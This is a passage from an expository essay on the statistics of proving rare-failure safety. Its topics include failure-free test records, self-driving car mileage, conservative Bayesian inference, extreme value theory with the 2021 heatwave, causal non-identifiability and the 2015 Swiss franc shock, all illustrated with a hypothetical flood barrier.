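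When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a clean run of any length gives only an even chance of another equally long. For the barrier, 10,000 clean cycles give an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean and about a 1% chance that the next million will be. The engineers could be 95% confident of a clean run only for about the next 500 cycles.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, since an engineer usually has some reason to trust the software. They therefore asked how strong a prior would have to be for a thousand failure-free hours to justify a 50% chance of another million. One prior that is strong enough gives the software, before any testing, a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The thousand hours raised this to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior.

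A strong prior needs its own evidence, and they found the usual kinds of evidence weak. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. A formal proof does not show that its description of the product and its environment is right. Britain's nuclear regulator never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate protective systems.

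### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet about five centuries. Google's self-driving fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

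Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since accumulated the miles through commercial service. It had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

These miles are enough to answer some questions, such as whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes against an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be somewhat higher, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 8.8 crashes, is only 15% of the human figure.

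Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over the same distance. The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. One death, whoever was at fault, would raise it to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.

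Still, we may learn whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers much sooner than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles suggests, because that figure assumes an improvement of only 20%. If driverless cars are five times as safe, 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027.

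The national death rate is a crude benchmark because crash rates vary widely between places. Occupancy also affects death rates, since a car with nobody inside has no occupants who could be killed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they could still distort a comparison of deaths.

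### Conservative Bayesian inference

When engineers cannot collect enough failure-free data, they have to combine what they have with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution over the failure rate, which few engineers could justify in detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion is highly sensitive to the details of that prior.

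Conservative Bayesian inference requires the engineers to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, for instance that before testing they were 90% confident that the flood probability was at most 10⁻⁹. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

In a simple version for the barrier, the engineers have prior confidence θ that the flood probability is no higher than ε, and they want to know whether it is below the specified limit p*. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, because within the safe range that is where a clean record is least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p*, where the barrier violates the specification but a clean record counts against it as little as possible. By Bayes' theorem, the engineers' confidence after n clean cycles is then at least

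θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ].

The table gives this minimum confidence for ε = 10⁻⁹, model A's figure, and p* = 10⁻⁶.

| Confidence before testing | After 10,000 clean cycles | After 300,000 | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 69.0% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 92.4% | 99.4% |

The engineers' existing record barely changes their confidence, whatever level they started from. Three million failure-free cycles would change it a lot, though someone who started at 10% would still be far from sure. The method protects the engineers from unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it cannot check θ itself. If they are 90% confident in model A because its bell curve fits ordinary surges well, they will end up 90.1% confident that the barrier is safe, even if it actually follows model B.

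*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the least favourable prior also depends on the question. If the engineers want the average flood probability instead of their confidence that the probability is below the limit, the worst place for the remaining 10% of belief is near 10⁻⁴. That probability would mean many floods, but it is low enough that 10,000 clean cycles are weak evidence against it. The average could then be as high as 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly four times the limit, even though the engineers are 90% confident in a figure a thousand times below the limit.

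*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several extensions. Engineers can include some prior confidence that the software has no faults at all. They can also carry over evidence from before a change to the vehicle if they are willing to assume that the change was an improvement. In "confidence bootstrapping", a developer deploys the vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation so far to put a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next limited period without a failure. This requires much less data than a claim about the vehicle's whole life. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) also proposes working gradually towards a probabilistic limit, because rare situations make it impractical to prove an AI-controlled machine safe in every possible scenario.

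### Whether the future resembles the record

All these calculations assume that future conditions match past ones. The simple formulas also treat each cycle or mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of later use, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a system's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

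Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow, and it combines results from many software releases. It is good evidence of how those releases performed on average on those streets. Applying it to a new release or to a Minneapolis winter requires further argument.

Crash reductions vary even between the cities where the cars already operate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries, the reduction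 was instead smaller in Phoenix (71%) than in San Francisco (90%). Differences in the outcomes counted and the benchmarks used probably explain much of the disagreement.

The barrier engineers could collect data faster by pooling records, as Waymo does across its fleet. Three hundred similar barriers would supply three million cycles in about 14 years. But barriers on the same coast face the same storms, so 14 years without a severe storm could make them all look safe, and the pooled record would provide much less evidence than three million independent cycles.

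If human operators closed every gate early, pooling would not help with late closures. Two models that differ only on late closures would predict the same data, so the total variation distance between them would stay at zero. Even if only one in a hundred of the new controller's closures came late, the engineers would have to show that fewer than one in 10,000 late closures causes a flood.

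## Extending a fitted tail beyond the largest observation

The barrier engineers cannot collect three million flood-free cycles, but their 10,000 cycles include many high water levels that did not cause a flood. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the highest observations to estimate the probability of still higher ones. Hydrologists, climate scientists and financial risk managers rely on it.

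### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

The classical method divides a record into equal blocks, usually years, and keeps only the highest value in each. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for these maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. If their distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down as the blocks get longer, it must settle down to a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. The probability that a block's maximum is no higher than x is then

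G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ and the scale σ describe where the maxima lie and how widely they spread. The shape ξ, which is the extreme value index, controls the tail. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)) and the tail falls away exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law, with the probability of exceeding x falling like x^(−1/ξ), and from ξ = 0.5 upwards the variance is infinite.

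Engineers usually want a return level, the value that a year's maximum has a 1 in T chance of exceeding:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

The other method keeps every observation above a high threshold u. The amounts by which these observations exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ as the maxima and a scale σ_u of its own:

Pr(Y > u + x | Y > u) = (1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ),

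or e^(−x/σ_u) when ξ is zero. Multiplying by the probability of exceeding u in the first place gives the probability of exceeding u + x. This method uses more of the data, but extremes tend to come in clusters. One storm can raise several tides in a row, and the analyst has to avoid counting them as independent.

Both methods assume that the data's distribution lies in a domain of attraction, meaning that its maxima converge to one of the GEV forms. Nearly all continuous textbook distributions meet this condition, though one whose tail probability falls only as 1/ln x does not. The bigger worry in practice is that the theorem describes a limit, and nobody can tell from a finite record how close the record is to that limit. Suppose one high tide in 100,000 coincides with a kind of storm that produces much larger surges. The true tail then has the shape of those storms' surges, but a record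 without such a storm contains information only about the other surges. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that a forecast with the wrong tail shape can score almost as well as the true distribution, so a good forecast score would not show that the fitted tail has the right shape either.

### A flood level 15 units above the threshold

Suppose the engineers choose a threshold that one cycle in a hundred exceeds, which gives them about 100 exceedances. The fitted scale is 1 unit, and a flood starts 15 units above the threshold. Suppose also that model A's fault affects the whole upper tail, so that high water short of a flood is informative. The table gives the results for four shapes.

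| Shape ξ | Height that 1 exceedance in 100 passes | Chance that an exceedance reaches flood level | Flood probability per cycle | Flood level needed to meet the 10⁻⁶ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 15.1 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 26.5 |

With a shape of −0.1, the water cannot rise more than 10 units above the threshold, so a flood is impossible. With a shape of 0, the flood probability is close to model A's, and with a shape of 0.2, it matches model B's. But the heights in the second column, which are about the highest that 100 exceedances would reach, differ by only a few units.

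The usual maximum likelihood estimate of the shape ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.1 and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.3. That interval covers every row of the table, so the engineers could not tell whether a flood is impossible or ten times as likely as the specification allows.

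Using the best estimate of the shape and ignoring its uncertainty can greatly understate the flood probability. If the engineers' beliefs about the shape follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they treat the scale as known, the average flood probability is about 10⁻⁶, about 300 times the probability for a shape of exactly 0. Almost all of that average comes from shapes above 0.05.

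Heavy tails can also have ordinary causes. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case. If the rate follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ, the outcomes as a whole follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape γ. Suppose surges have an exponential tail in any one kind of weather, but the tail's rate of decay varies between kinds of weather, with a standard deviation of 32% of its mean. That variation is enough to give a shape of 0.1, which makes a surge of 15 units about 340 times as likely as it would be with a fixed rate.

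### What the theory achieves when its assumptions hold

The theory can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the true shape is 0, about 280 exceedances would typically be enough to show with 95% confidence that the shape is below 0.0985, the value at which the flood probability reaches the limit. Collecting them takes roughly 28,000 cycles, compared with three million for an engineer who only counts floods. But the engineers have to assume that water levels up to the flood level follow the same curve as the exceedances they have recorded.

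Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, tested how well the method works when there is plenty of data. They simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean. Its weather statistics are the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, so they could join data from many places into a single record of nearly 13,000 years. For daily rainfall at about 40 degrees latitude, the block and threshold methods gave almost identical return levels for return periods beyond about six years.

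They then cut the record into short pieces and fitted each one separately. With ten years of data, the typical fit underestimated the return levels for all periods longer than about ten years. The estimates also varied enormously. The middle half of those for the 1,000-year level spanned 28.6 mm, about as much rain as falls on the wettest day in 500. Thirty-year pieces did much better, and across different latitudes and variables the bias mostly disappeared once the pieces reached 30 to 50 years.

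Averaging over many short records did not remove the bias, so the average of a thousand separate ten-year fits is precise but wrong. This matters for the barrier because 10,000 high tides cover only about 14 years, while a flood probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a return period of about 1,400 years. If engineers fitted a separate tail for each of 300 barriers, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not correct the error. Wind engineers face a similar problem. Wang (2023), in *On reducing bias at high return levels for extreme value analysis*, warns that with some 20 years of gust data, an unreliable estimate of the tail's shape can cause large errors in the 1,000-year wind speed.

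### The June 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees and killed an estimated 900 people. The village of Lytton set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C, and a wildfire burned through it the next day.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year since 1950. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution whose location rises with global temperature, and it described the data up to 2020 very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which implies an upper bound. The bound was 35.5 °C for the climate of 2021, with an uncertainty of 1.3 °C at two standard errors. In June 2021 the average reached 39.7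 °C, above both the bound and the previous record of 34.0 °C.

The fitted distribution had assigned this event zero probability. The event was more than six standard errors above the estimated bound, so the stated uncertainty was also too small. A verifier that used this distribution as its world model could have proved that no such day would occur.

Philip and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the distribution.

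| Data used in the fit | Shape | Return period of the 2021 event |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | About −0.4 | Infinite |
| Up to 2020, allowing only distributions under which 39.7 °C is possible | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Up to and including 2021 | Between −0.5 and 0 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

The bound lies σ/|ξ| above the location, so changing the shape from −0.4 to −0.2 doubles that distance if the scale stays the same. The second fit described the earlier years noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fully satisfying but used the last for their estimate of 1,000 years. Analysts often leave out the event that prompted a study. They chose it because it was extreme, so including it can make such events look too common. In this case, however, leaving it out meant discarding the most informative observation in the record.

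A return period of 1,000 years is less surprising than it sounds. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so a similar event could have occurred in any of some 60 areas of that size. Philip and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a heatwave this rare somewhere on land about every 15 years.

### The fit, the record or the physics

Climate scientists have disagreed about why the fitted bound failed. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, blamed the practice of fitting each weather station separately, or averaging a region into one series. Neighbouring stations have similar climates and experience the same heatwaves, so modelling all the stations together can extract more information from the same years. They fitted four models to data through 2020 from 438 American stations, and counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded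 the model's best estimate of the upper bound. The share was 38% for single-station fits that allowed only for greenhouse gases, and 28% for those that also allowed for drought, El Niño and urban growth. Requiring the distribution to vary smoothly between stations reduced it to 10.3%, and modelling how heat affects many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%.

Their full model generally gave the temperatures of 2021 a probability of between 5% and 30% for that summer, which is hard to reconcile with a once-in-1,000-years event. Part of the difference is that their stations exclude Canada, where the heat was most intense. The model also used a drought index that covers June to August 2021 and depends partly on temperature. Nobody could have known its value in advance, and the heatwave probably raised it.

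A larger study had similar results. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, took annual maximum temperatures from 7,992 stations around the world, set aside about 1,540 that were far above the usual maxima, and fitted four models to the rest. The simplest single-station model gave at least a 90% probability that the upper bound was high enough to allow the event for only 16.2% of the events set aside. The full spatial model did so for 85.7%.

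The ordinary checks would have led an analyst to the wrong model. All four models passed a graphical comparison with the data used to fit them. A standard criterion that estimates predictive accuracy from those data ranked the simplest model first, although it had the worst log score on the events set aside. The test on those events is also flawed, because scoring models only on extreme outcomes can favor models that overstate the chance of extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. For example, a model with no upper bound would have allowed for every event. The results do show that single-station bounds are often too low, but they are weaker evidence that the spatial model's probabilities are right.

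Others blamed the short record. In *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (2023), Zeder, Sippel and Fischer pooled dozens of runs of two climate models to get an accurate 100-year return level. They then fitted a GEV distribution to 71 years of a single run, as an analyst would have to do with real observations. The short records tended to give return levels that were too low and return periods that were too long. This bias was worse during rapid warming and vanished in larger samples. Including the extreme event in the fit also biased the estimates.

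Zeder and colleagues report in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (2023) that the simulations also contained heatwaves like that of 2021, which would have been impossible under a distribution fitted to the preceding years. They also studied artificial data drawn from GEV distributions, where the theory's assumptions hold exactly. They traced the bias to the short series, which makes maximum likelihood underestimate the shape parameter. Bayesian estimation reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

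The 2021 heatwave may also have belonged to a different population of events. Philip and colleagues considered this and suggested that feedbacks might have amplified the heat in a way they had not in earlier heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues that supports the idea. In that study, the GEV distribution no longer fitted well at many stations once the data included 2021. Unusually, a band of moist air over the Pacific had released heat by condensation a few days before the heatwave, warming the air that later sank over the region.

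Philip and colleagues found that the atmospheric circulation on 28 June was probably not exceptional, even though the temperatures were. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) summarizes later research, which found that similar factors contributed to past heatwaves, but that several of these factors were exceptionally strong in 2021. Weather forecasters, whose models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, made good predictions of the heat several days ahead.

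Later estimates of how rare the 2021 heatwave was still vary widely. In a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, one climate model produced comparable temperatures about once in 100,000 years. Malinina and Gillett (2024) criticised earlier studies for using arbitrary rectangular regions and concluded that the heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought.

The short record and the choice of fit are probably enough to explain why the 2021 heatwave exceeded the fitted bound. The two problems partly overlap, since a spatial model makes up for missing years with data from other places. In Zeder and colleagues' simulations, events exceeded the fitted bound even when the data came from the assumed distribution, so such an event is weak evidence of new physics. The simulations don't rule out new physics in 2021, and a single event cannot show whether the heatwave was a tail event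 or came from an unobserved regime. If it came from a new regime, even a perfect fit to the earlier data may be a poor guide to the next heatwave.

### Tails fixed by a model's design

The heatwave analysts at least estimated the tail's shape from data. In many models, the modeller fixed the shape by choosing a convenient distribution, perhaps without thinking about the tail.

The most common choice is a normal likelihood, which assumes that observations scatter around the model's prediction in a bell curve. The data then determine only the curve's centre and spread, and ordinary observations dominate both estimates. If the barrier engineers fit a bell curve to all their water levels, one level in a hundred under that curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Those levels exceed this threshold by 0.34 standard deviations on average. A flood level that exceeds the threshold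 by 15 times this average excess is 7.4 standard deviations above the mean. A water level above the threshold has about a 6 × 10⁻¹² chance of reaching that flood level, which is about 50,000 times smaller than under the exponential tail in the earlier table.

The bell curve's tail has the same limiting shape parameter as the exponential's, 0, but it approaches that limit very slowly. Extrapolating from a threshold this low with the limiting formula therefore gives a very different answer from the bell curve itself. A Bayesian analysis does little to correct the tail. With a standard vague prior, averaging over the unknown mean and spread turns the forecast into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail, but after 10,000 observations the shape parameter of that tail is only about 0.0001.

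Neural networks can have the same limitation. A normalising flow is a network that learns to transform random noise from a simple base distribution, usually a bell curve, into samples that resemble the data. Many such networks are Lipschitz maps, meaning that there is a constant L for which changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times as much. If Z is the noise and f the network, then |f(Z)| is at most |f(0)| + L|Z|, and so

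Pr(|f(Z)| > x) ≤ Pr(|Z| > (x − |f(0)|)/L).

The right-hand side is the tail of a bell curve that the network has stretched and shifted. Training can increase L, which makes large values more likely, but the tail will still fall at least as fast as some bell curve's. In one popular design, the neural spline flow, the network leaves its input unchanged outside a fixed interval, so the tail there is determined entirely by the modeller's choice of noise.

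*A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2023) demonstrated the problem with a sum of four squared Student's t variables, which has a very heavy tail. A flow with Gaussian base noise reproduced the bulk of the distribution well, but its tail fell away much too fast. The same sort of network matched both the bulk and the tail when the base noise had the right kind of tail.

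One method derives the right kind of tail from the text of a probabilistic program before any samples are drawn. It describes most tails by three numbers, ν, σ and ρ, where the density far out behaves like x^ν e^(−σx^ρ). A bell curve has ρ = 2 and an exponential distribution has ρ = 1. Power laws form a separate class. The method starts from the tails of the program's basic random draws and applies a rule for each operation. Squaring a variable halves ρ, so the square of a bell-curve variable has an exponential type of tail. Adding two independent variables with different ρ gives the heavier of the two tails. The method also covers posterior distributions, by working backwards through the operations that link a parameter to the data. It can't represent every tail exactly. For example, the log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities that grow by multiplication, has a tail lighter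 than any power law but heavier than any in the three-number family.

Such an analysis can reveal assumptions the programmer never meant to make. Suppose the barrier's world model calculates how long the channel takes to drain by dividing the volume of water by the rate of flow, and describes the flow with a bell curve. A bell curve gives some probability to flows very close to zero, so the drainage time has a power-law tail with a shape of 1, far heavier than anything in the earlier table. If another line of the program draws surge heights from a bell curve, the analysis would give ρ = 2 for them. The analysis cannot show whether real surges behave that way, but an auditor who sees the result can ask the engineers what reason they have to think so.

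## Conditions from which there are no data

Extreme value theory requires data on high water to extrapolate to higher water. If human operators closed the barrier's gates early in all 10,000 cycles, the engineers have no late closures to extrapolate from.

### Equal likelihoods

Suppose two models, C and D, agree about everything that happens after an early closure. Under C, a late closure is just as safe. Under D, one late closure in a thousand jams a gate and causes a flood. Let x be the conditions in a cycle, including when the gates closed, and y what happened. By Bayes' theorem,

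p(D | data) / p(C | data) = [p(D) / p(C)] × ∏ᵢ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, C)].

Every recorded x is an early closure, and C and D give the same probabilities for early closures, so every factor in the product is 1. The odds between the models are therefore the same after ten billion such cycles as before the first. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the model.

Whether the barrier meets its specification then depends on the prior. If the engineers give D a probability of 1% and the new controller always closes late, the flood probability averaged over the two models is at least 10⁻⁵ per cycle, ten times the limit. They would need to give D a probability below 0.1% to get under the limit, and no record of early closures can justify lowering it that far.

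If engineers assume that the friction on a gate rises with the current according to a certain formula, early closures provide information about late ones. But another model could follow the formula for early closures, depart from it for late ones, and have the same likelihood.

### The appeal to simplicity

One reply is that D looks contrived, because it copies C and adds a special rule for late closures. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, and a statistician can build this preference into the prior, for instance by halving a model's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If D takes ten more bits to describe than C, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of C.

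That is a reason to prefer C, and people could hardly learn anything general from data without some preference of this kind, because countless rivals to any theory fit the observations so far but predict different ones in the future. But the preference is not a test of C, since the data leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. The odds also depend on the language used to count the bits. A hydraulic engineer might find it simpler to suppose that gates jam above a certain current than that they close equally well against any current. Simple models can also fail outside the range of their data, as the one-parameter golf model of Gelman and colleagues did on long putts.

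The engineers could try to test the preference by counting how often similar simple extrapolations have worked before. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software development methods, they would need about a thousand comparable successes, with no failures, to reduce the doubt about C to 0.1%.

### How a regime goes unobserved

Some new conditions, such as a surge higher than any on record, lie outside the range of the recorded inputs. These are the easiest to notice, because the engineers can compare each input with its recorded minimum and maximum. But they may miss a new combination of familiar values, such as a high tide, heavy rain and a strong wind on the same night.

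A background condition may also have stayed the same throughout the record. All 10,000 cycles might have used the same gates in a channel of the same depth. The data then contain no information about what a different depth would do, and people often don't record something that never changes. *Position* (2026) describes a similar gap in science. Research communities agree on standard procedures for turning raw measurements into datasets, but rarely specify when those procedures will stop working as sensors, sites or noise levels change.

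Finally, the data omit actions that nobody has taken, such as closing the gates late. A controller optimised against the world model may even favour such actions. Even when an action is in the data, its effects can remain poorly understood because people chose when to take it. Suppose the operators had closed the gates late a few hundred times, but only when they could see that the current was weak. If all of those closures had gone well, they would still be little evidence of how a controller would perform if it closed late in every current.

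### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about what we see from questions about what would happen if we acted. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction exact with structural causal models. Such a model has hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from the background variables and other observed variables. To predict the effect of setting a variable X to a value x, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), one replaces the function for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

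In one example, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looked good because doctors gave it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease developed that symptom. An analyst who knew how the doctors chose whom to treat could correct for this.

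Another example has no such remedy. In two different models, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of treatment. In the first model, one hidden coin toss decides whether a patient is treated and another decides whether the patient recovers. The treatment does nothing, so if everyone received it, half would still recover.

The second model also has two hidden coins, but patients receive the treatment when the coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment also cures anyone whose first coin is tails and second is heads.

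| Hidden coins | Treated in the record | Recovers in the record | Recovers if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

The patients the treatment would cure never receive it, because their coins don't match. In the record, each combination of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the cases, as in the first model. If doctors treated everyone, three quarters would recover. More records of the same kind could never distinguish the models, but a randomised trial would.

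Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every structural causal model has a rival that matches it on all observational data but differs on the effect of some intervention. Their causal hierarchy theorem also covers a third kind of question, such as what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. For almost all models, even perfect knowledge of every experiment cannot answer some of these questions. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, similarly show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, the topological term for a negligibly small set.

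These theorems don't rule out causal inference that starts from assumptions. If analysts know which variables influence which, they can often calculate the effect of an action from observational data. A common and weaker assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables don't look independent by coincidence when one affects the other. Applied to the coin models, this assumption selects the first, because in the second the treatment works but looks useless. This is the same preference for simplicity as before, and it gives the wrong answer if the second model is true. The data can't show whether it has, because both models produce the same record.

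### The Lucas critique

Economists had met a version of this problem decades earlier. They used large statistical models to compare possible government policies, and trusted the comparisons because the models made good short-term forecasts. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that good forecasts were not a reason to trust the comparisons. The equations summarised how people had behaved under past policies, but people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy would change the equations.

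A simplified economy shows how this happens. Suppose output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expect:

output gap = a × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has varied randomly around 2% for decades, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits the equation "output gap = a × (inflation − 2)" will find that it forecasts well. According to this equation, a government that holds inflation at 6% will get an extra 4a of output every year. But people would come to expect 6%, and the extra output would disappear. A model with expectations fixed at 2% and a model in which they adapt make the same predictions as long as the old policy lasts.

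Many economists responded by building models from quantities that they hoped policy would not change, such as tastes and technology. Others have disputed how often a policy change has broken a model in this way. A model of the barrier could break like this if ships' captains start arriving later once they learn that the gates stay open longer.

### When only the inputs change

Learning may be easier under what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule that links them to outcomes stays the same. At the barrier, this would mean that the same physics governs the gates but the currents are stronger.

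In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that has inputs and outcomes from the old conditions but only inputs from the new ones. The barrier engineers would be in this position if they had measured the new currents but not yet closed a gate against them. Even if the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the old and new inputs are similar and the rules the learner considers include one that works well in both conditions. A popular remedy gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues constructed two tasks with indistinguishable training inputs and showed that this remedy greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

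Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, considered much stronger assumptions and found that the amount of data required can still grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. But they also found that most of those data can be inputs from the new conditions with no recorded outcomes, and such inputs are often easy to collect.

### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

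On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank set a floor of 1.20 francs under the price of the euro, and for over three years it bought foreign currency to keep the euro from falling below it. *After the minimum exchange rate* (Zurbrügg, 2015) calls the floor the bank's key policy instrument in that period. The euro weakened in early January 2015, and on 15 January the bank stopped defending the floor. According to *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* (Jordan, 2015), the bank could have continued only by rapidly increasing its purchases.

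The euro fell as low as 0.8517 francs that day, according to Daily FT's *Switzerland ends euro minimum exchange rate, cuts interest rate* (2015). The European Central Bank's daily exchange rate for the euro went from 1.201 to 1.028 francs, a move of about 16%.

In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) applied six standard risk models to the 1,000 trading days before the shock. The floor was in force on about 860 of those days. Banks used such models with their regulators' approval. Their usual output is the 1% value at risk, a loss that should be exceeded on only one day in a hundred. The table gives this value for a €1,000 position, using figures from the article's companion page of the same title (2015). The last column shows how often each model implied that a move the size of the Swiss shock would happen.

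| Model | Value at risk, 14 January | Value at risk, 19 January | Implied frequency of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.04 | €14.90 | Not calculated |
| Moving average | €11.43 | €16.19 | Once in about 10²¹⁷ years |
| Weighted average favouring recent days | €1.64 | €89.36 | Too rare to compute |
| GARCH | €1.78 | €123.48 | Too rare to compute |
| GARCH with heavier tails | €2.26 | €218.01 | Once in 14 million years |
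| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | €15.89 | Once in 109 years |

The move was worth about €150 on this position, at least ten times the figure any of the models gave for the day before. GARCH models estimate how volatile a price is from its recent movements. They and the weighted average gave the lowest figures before the announcement because the floor had kept recent movements tiny. After it, they gave the highest. Danielsson argues that these later figures were too high, because the jump had closed the gap between the floor and the market's valuation of the franc, so there was no reason to expect another.

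Extreme value theory looks much better than the rest, but its answer was unstable. With a window of 500 days, all of them under the floor, the estimate changed from once in 109 years to once in about 4,900. (The figure for the heavier-tailed GARCH model also varies, and is 2.1 million years in the article itself.)

Daily returns were probably the wrong data for this question, which depended on whether the bank would keep the floor. The relevant record is about 860 days without a removal. By the rule of three, this implies only that the daily chance of removal was below about 0.35%. Even if a central bank's decision could be treated as a daily lottery draw, which is doubtful, that limit allows a better than even chance of removal within a year. Danielsson thinks anyone who considered how costly the purchases had become would have judged removal fairly likely, and a large jump inevitable once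 it happened.

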